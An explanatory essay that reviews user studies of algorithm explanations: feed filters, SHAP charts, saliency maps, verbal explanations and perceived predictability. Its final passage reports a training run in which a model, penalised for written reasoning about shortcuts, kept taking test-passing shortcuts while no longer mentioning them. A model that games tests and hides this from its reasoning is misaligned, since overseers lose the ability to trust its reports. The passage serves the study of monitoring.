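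People who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook noticeably longer than people who didn't, nor did they have noticeably more friends. But they had done more with the site. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook showed such managers how many people each post reached. None of the six people who had never adjusted their feed's settings knew about the filter. Experimenting with the settings may have taught people about it, or people who already knew may have been more inclined to experiment.

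FeedVis also let users say what they would change. On average, they moved 43% of their friends to a different group, but only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden". More than half of the 40 users came to appreciate the filter during the session, often because they found that the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges that did not concern them.

Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered questions by email. Eslami and colleagues report that 83% had changed how they used Facebook, but also mention nine who reported no change, which doesn't fit that figure. Twenty-one had started trying to influence what they saw, by changing settings or choosing more carefully which posts to "like". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One person had given up Facebook. The study had no control group, and participants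 reported their own changes in behaviour.

People clearly learned from FeedVis that the filter existed. It showed them which posts were missing but not why, and Facebook reportedly used close to 100,000 factors to choose. Someone who afterwards "liked" fewer posts to shape the feed was acting on a theory that the display could not confirm. Several people said they felt more knowledgeable, and they were right about the filter's existence, but the study did not test whether they could predict what it would hide.

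In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the ranking, then asked them to predict which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Participants were most accurate when the ranking followed an idea they could recognise, when it followed only one idea, and when they judged posts much as the algorithm did. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance.

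Complexity alone did not determine whether people could predict a program's rankings. They could predict some produced by large language models but not some based on simple word counts. A feed that combines likes, comments, viewing time and the age of a post does not follow one recognisable idea, so users would probably learn little about its rules from a display like FeedVis, however clearly it showed the results. The E-meter scored mood, which is a single, familiar idea, but it would have failed a different condition because its scoring of "not thrilled" did not match what users took the phrase to mean.

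## Charts that explain machine-learning predictions

The E-meter gave a word the same weight in every text, so a user who learned that "upset" counted heavily could rely on that next time. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others. For example, a high income might matter more to a bank's model when the applicant has large debts. Designers often try to make such models easier to understand by adding a local explanation, which describes why the model gave a particular output. Users then have to work out for themselves how the model behaves in general.

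### How an additive explanation works

Many local explanations are additive. They start from the model's average output, known as the base value, and assign each fact about the case a positive or negative contribution. The contributions add up to the output:

output = base value + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Suppose a model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and its average prediction is 0.50. Ana has a high income, large debts and many years in the same job. A chart of her prediction would have a bar for each contribution:

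| Fact about Ana | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.50 |
| High income | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Large debts | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Many years in the same job | +0.05 | 0.60 |

It would be natural to conclude that a high income is worth 0.20. The model's other predictions show why that is wrong. For applicants with many years in the same job, this invented model predicts:

| | Large debts | Small debts |
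|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Low income | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Each prediction is 0.10 lower for applicants who are new to their jobs. All eight kinds of applicant are equally common. A high income raises the prediction by 0.50 for someone with large debts but by only 0.10 for someone with small debts, so income has no single effect in this model.

SHAP, a popular software package for explaining predictions, deals with this by averaging. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Imagine learning the facts about Ana one at a time and calculating the average prediction for all applicants who match what is known so far. If her income comes first, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.65, a gain of 0.15. If her debts come first, the average falls to 0.30, and her income then raises it to 0.55, a gain of 0.25. The contribution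 of her income is the average of the two gains, 0.20. (Her years in the job add the same amount whenever they come, so they don't affect this calculation.)

Ben has the same income as Ana and as many years in his job, but small debts. If his income comes first, the gain is again 0.15. If his debts come first, the average rises to 0.70, and his income then raises it to 0.75, a gain of 0.05. His income's contribution to his prediction is the mean of these two gains, 0.10, which is half of what the same income contributes to Ana's.

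Both charts are correct, but they are easy to misuse. If Ana had a low income, her prediction would drop to 0.10, but someone who has seen her chart might expect it to drop by only 0.20, to 0.40. Ana's chart would also be identical if the model were much simpler and a high income always added 0.20. To tell the two models apart, a user would have to look at someone like Ben, whose prediction is 0.80 in the first model and would be 0.90 in the simpler one.

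### Rating, testing and rating again

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) examined whether people overrate what they learn from additive explanations. They adapted Rozenblit and Keil's method, in which people rate their understanding several times. Participants acted as private lenders on a loan website, and a model predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. This risk averaged 32%. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which vote on the answer.

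The display was a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells showed facts that raised the predicted risk, blue cells showed facts that lowered it, and stronger colours showed larger contributions. Users could point at a cell to see the size of the contribution. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. Users could also sort the table, load another 16 requests, or enter an invented request to see what the model would predict. The model used seven facts about each borrower, which allow 384 combinations, so one screen could show only about 4% of them.

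Forty people recruited through a university took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, recruited online, worked alone and began by rating their understanding after seeing only the predictions. Both groups then explored the coloured table, described in writing how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each step:

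| Average rating after | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the predictions | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the coloured table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their errors were smaller than these scores suggest. Most questions asked participants to choose one of five ranges of risk, and their answers were on average about one range away from the right one.

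The online group felt they understood the model fairly well before seeing any explanation, and the coloured table raised their rating of their understanding by only 0.42. They stayed confident until they saw their results, whereas the moderated group became less confident as soon as they had to write an explanation. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference to effort. Moderated participants explored the table for almost ten minutes on average, while online participants spent less than four. The online group were also more confident in their individual predictions, though slightly less accurate.

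At the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. This suggests that many had overrated it, but doesn't show by how much. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others and a 7 meant also understanding how the facts interacted, so a person could truthfully claim a 4 and still get most of the predictions wrong. Some of the fall may also reflect the general loss of confidence that Meyers and his co-authors found, and the study had no control group to check for this.

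Nobody took the prediction test without the coloured table, so it is also unclear how much the table taught people. Six participants thought aloud as they used it, and their comments reveal some of their mistakes. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk, without noticing that the borrowers' gender also affected those predictions. Some assumed that each additional dependant would push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they saw that this was false. All six realised that the facts about a borrower interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They also struggled to tell whether an unusual case revealed a general rule.

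### Data scientists and explanation charts

People who build models for a living have similar trouble. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use charts to examine a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had set up six problems that data scientists often face. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38.

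The jump was visible in the charts, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant noticed it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

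That rating was about the charts, so it doesn't directly show that participants overrated their understanding of the model. The participant who noticed the jump read the chart correctly but mistook a fault in the data for a fact about income. However, Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

In a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, some saw SHAP charts and others saw charts of a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each fact and adds them up. In such a model, a given income always contributes the same amount, whatever the other facts are. People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately, were more confident that they understood them and reported less mental effort. Their extra confidence was therefore at least partly justified. The two models were almost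 equally accurate, which suggests that designers can sometimes use the simpler kind without losing much accuracy.

About half the participants in the survey saw charts with labels the researchers had rearranged so that the least important facts appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less likely to think the model was ready for use. Overall, about two-thirds of participants thought it was ready.

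Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later ran a controlled experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those who had explanation tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart that looks like an answer could prematurely give people the signal to stop looking that Keil describes.

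Explanations can also help a little. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, participants could study 12 similar ones that the network had already classified. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the network's decision. Those with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one image in 14. The heatmaps did help people name features that the network responded to, but knowing which features matter is evidently not enough to predict what the network will do with them.

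### Explanations in words

Some systems explain their answers in sentences, which users may find easier to follow than charts. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether such explanations help people notice what a system can't do. They asked several systems questions about images, some shown in colour and others in shades of grey. The 160 participants saw every image in colour and did not know that the systems had received some in grey. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw the explanations.

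The researchers chose questions that the systems answered correctly with the colour image and incorrectly with the grey one. In one case, a system had to name the season in a photograph. It answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry, although it had received only the grey image.

Participants rated the systems from 1 to 5. These are the ranges of average ratings across the systems when they had received grey images:

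| Rated ability | Answers only | Answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall competence | 1.60–1.91 | 1.88–2.21 |
| Recognising colours | 1.69–1.84 | 1.93–2.36 |

The ratings were low in both groups because people could see that the answers were wrong, but explanations raised every rating, including the one for recognising colours. Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of its actual performance.

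Some of the increase may have been reasonable, since a system that gives a wrong answer but correctly describes the shapes in an image has shown some ability. Participants even had a reason to rate the systems higher on colour, because the explanations sometimes named the right colours. But the systems could guess these from the question or the context, such as green for trees. Participants had no way of knowing this, so the explanations gave them misleading evidence. They could easily have formed a wrong mental model from it, although the experiment measured their opinion of the systems, not of their own understanding.

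### Feeling able to predict a program

All these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used systems much less capable than current ones. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) studied how well people judge their own ability to predict a program. They developed a questionnaire in which users rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

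In the main experiment, 200 people saw how a program had classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative. They then predicted how it would classify new reviews and filled in the questionnaire. Like the E-meter, the program added up scores for individual words and handled negation badly. For example, it classified "Wasn't good..." as positive.

For 50 participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, so the program could classify the same review differently on different occasions. Two reviews appeared twice among the examples, which gave people a chance to notice the inconsistency. These participants made significantly less accurate predictions than people who saw the program without noise, but they did not rate their version as significantly less predictable.

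The lower accuracy doesn't mean that participants understood the program less well, because even someone who knew every word's score could not have predicted the random part. Their mistake was not noticing how unpredictable the program had become. The evidence for this is limited because only 25 people saw each level of noise, so a small drop in their ratings could have gone undetected.

People did notice differences in predictability in an earlier experiment, where a fictional program sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people who read restaurant reviews rely on their own opinion of whether a review is positive, which makes the program seem familiar. This resembles the projection that Bonezzi and colleagues found in people's ratings of judges. People have no such opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A, so they have to look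 at what the program does.

The researchers also varied the explanations for the program without noise. Some participants saw heatmaps that shaded the important words, and others saw the same information as bar charts. People who saw heatmaps rated the program as more predictable than those who saw bar charts, but the type of explanation had no significant effect on the accuracy of their predictions. It is unclear whether the heatmaps made people more confident or the bar charts made them less so. Both charts showed how important each word was but not whether it counted as positive or negative, which may be why they did so little to improve accuracy.

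Across all 200 participants, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between perceived predictability and accuracy. But in an analysis that allowed for curved relationships and accounted for other factors, such as trust, people who felt better able to predict the program were moderately more accurate. Designers who only ask users whether a system seems predictable will therefore learn little about whether those users can predict it.

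### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues give three conditions for predicting how an algorithm ranks posts: availability, compactness and alignment. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it readily comes to mind. People expect a feed to favour posts with many likes, but few would think of ranking posts by the number of commas. An algorithm can use several measures and still be compact if people naturally combine them into one idea, as they might combine likes, views and reposts into popularity. Alignment depends on the user as well as the algorithm. A program that ranks posts by how funny they are is not aligned with a user who finds different posts funny.

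The conditions correspond to three steps in using a mental model: noticing what matters, combining it into a single idea, and applying that idea to a new case. The 25 algorithms included at least two for every combination of conditions met and failed. These are some of them:

| Posts ranked by | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality, as judged by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
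| Commas as a share of all punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good writing if the post has many likes, bad writing if it has few | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of likes, with random noise added | Yes | Yes | No |

Before the test, participants practised and were told after each attempt whether their prediction was right. In the test, they were right 85% of the time on average for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the others, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% on every algorithm that met all three conditions and at most 61.6% on any of the others.

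The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Each pair in the test contained one post the algorithm had ranked very high and one it had ranked very low, which made the right answer easier to see. The researchers also decided for themselves which conditions each algorithm met, and treated each condition as either met or not. In practice, an idea can be more or less familiar, and what an expert sees as one idea may be several to a beginner.

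Some participants predicted well with the wrong mental model. One put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time because length happened to match the ranking, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Among people whose algorithm met all three conditions, 61% described it largely or completely correctly, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. A prediction test therefore works best if it includes cases in which the wrong models people are likely to form give different answers from the algorithm.

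Popowski and colleagues did not show participants any charts, but they suggest that pointing out which features matter could make an algorithm more available. The coloured loan table directed people's attention to the facts that affected each prediction, but they learned little from it, possibly because they still had to combine seven interacting facts into one idea. If so, adding more detail to the table would not help much. People might do better with a loan model whose predictions closely followed a single idea, such as whether the borrower can afford the payments, even if the underlying calculation were more complicated.

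### Faithfulness

A display can improve people's understanding of a system only if it reflects what the system does. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer, and plausible if it sounds right. The explanation that mentioned green trees was plausible but not faithful, because the system had no information about colour. The experiment also suggests a way to check other systems. If an explanation refers to information that researchers have removed from the input, it can't be faithful.

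Some displays are faithful to the model by design. The charts of a generalised additive model show the contributions that the model adds up. Schuff and colleagues chose their review program because its charts likewise showed the word scores it used. A language model would have needed a separate method of explanation, and users' failure to predict the model might then have been due to that method.

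SHAP's contributions always add up to the model's output, but as Ana's chart showed, that alone doesn't make them a full description of the model. Chromik and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not be faithful, and that someone can manipulate the explanations to deceive users.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to see how the model reached its conclusion. The reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer, and training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended, such as writing a program that passes its tests but fails at everything else.

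After the penalty, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To notice the problem, a reader would have had to compare the reasoning with what the model did, because reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut looks the same whether or not the model took one.
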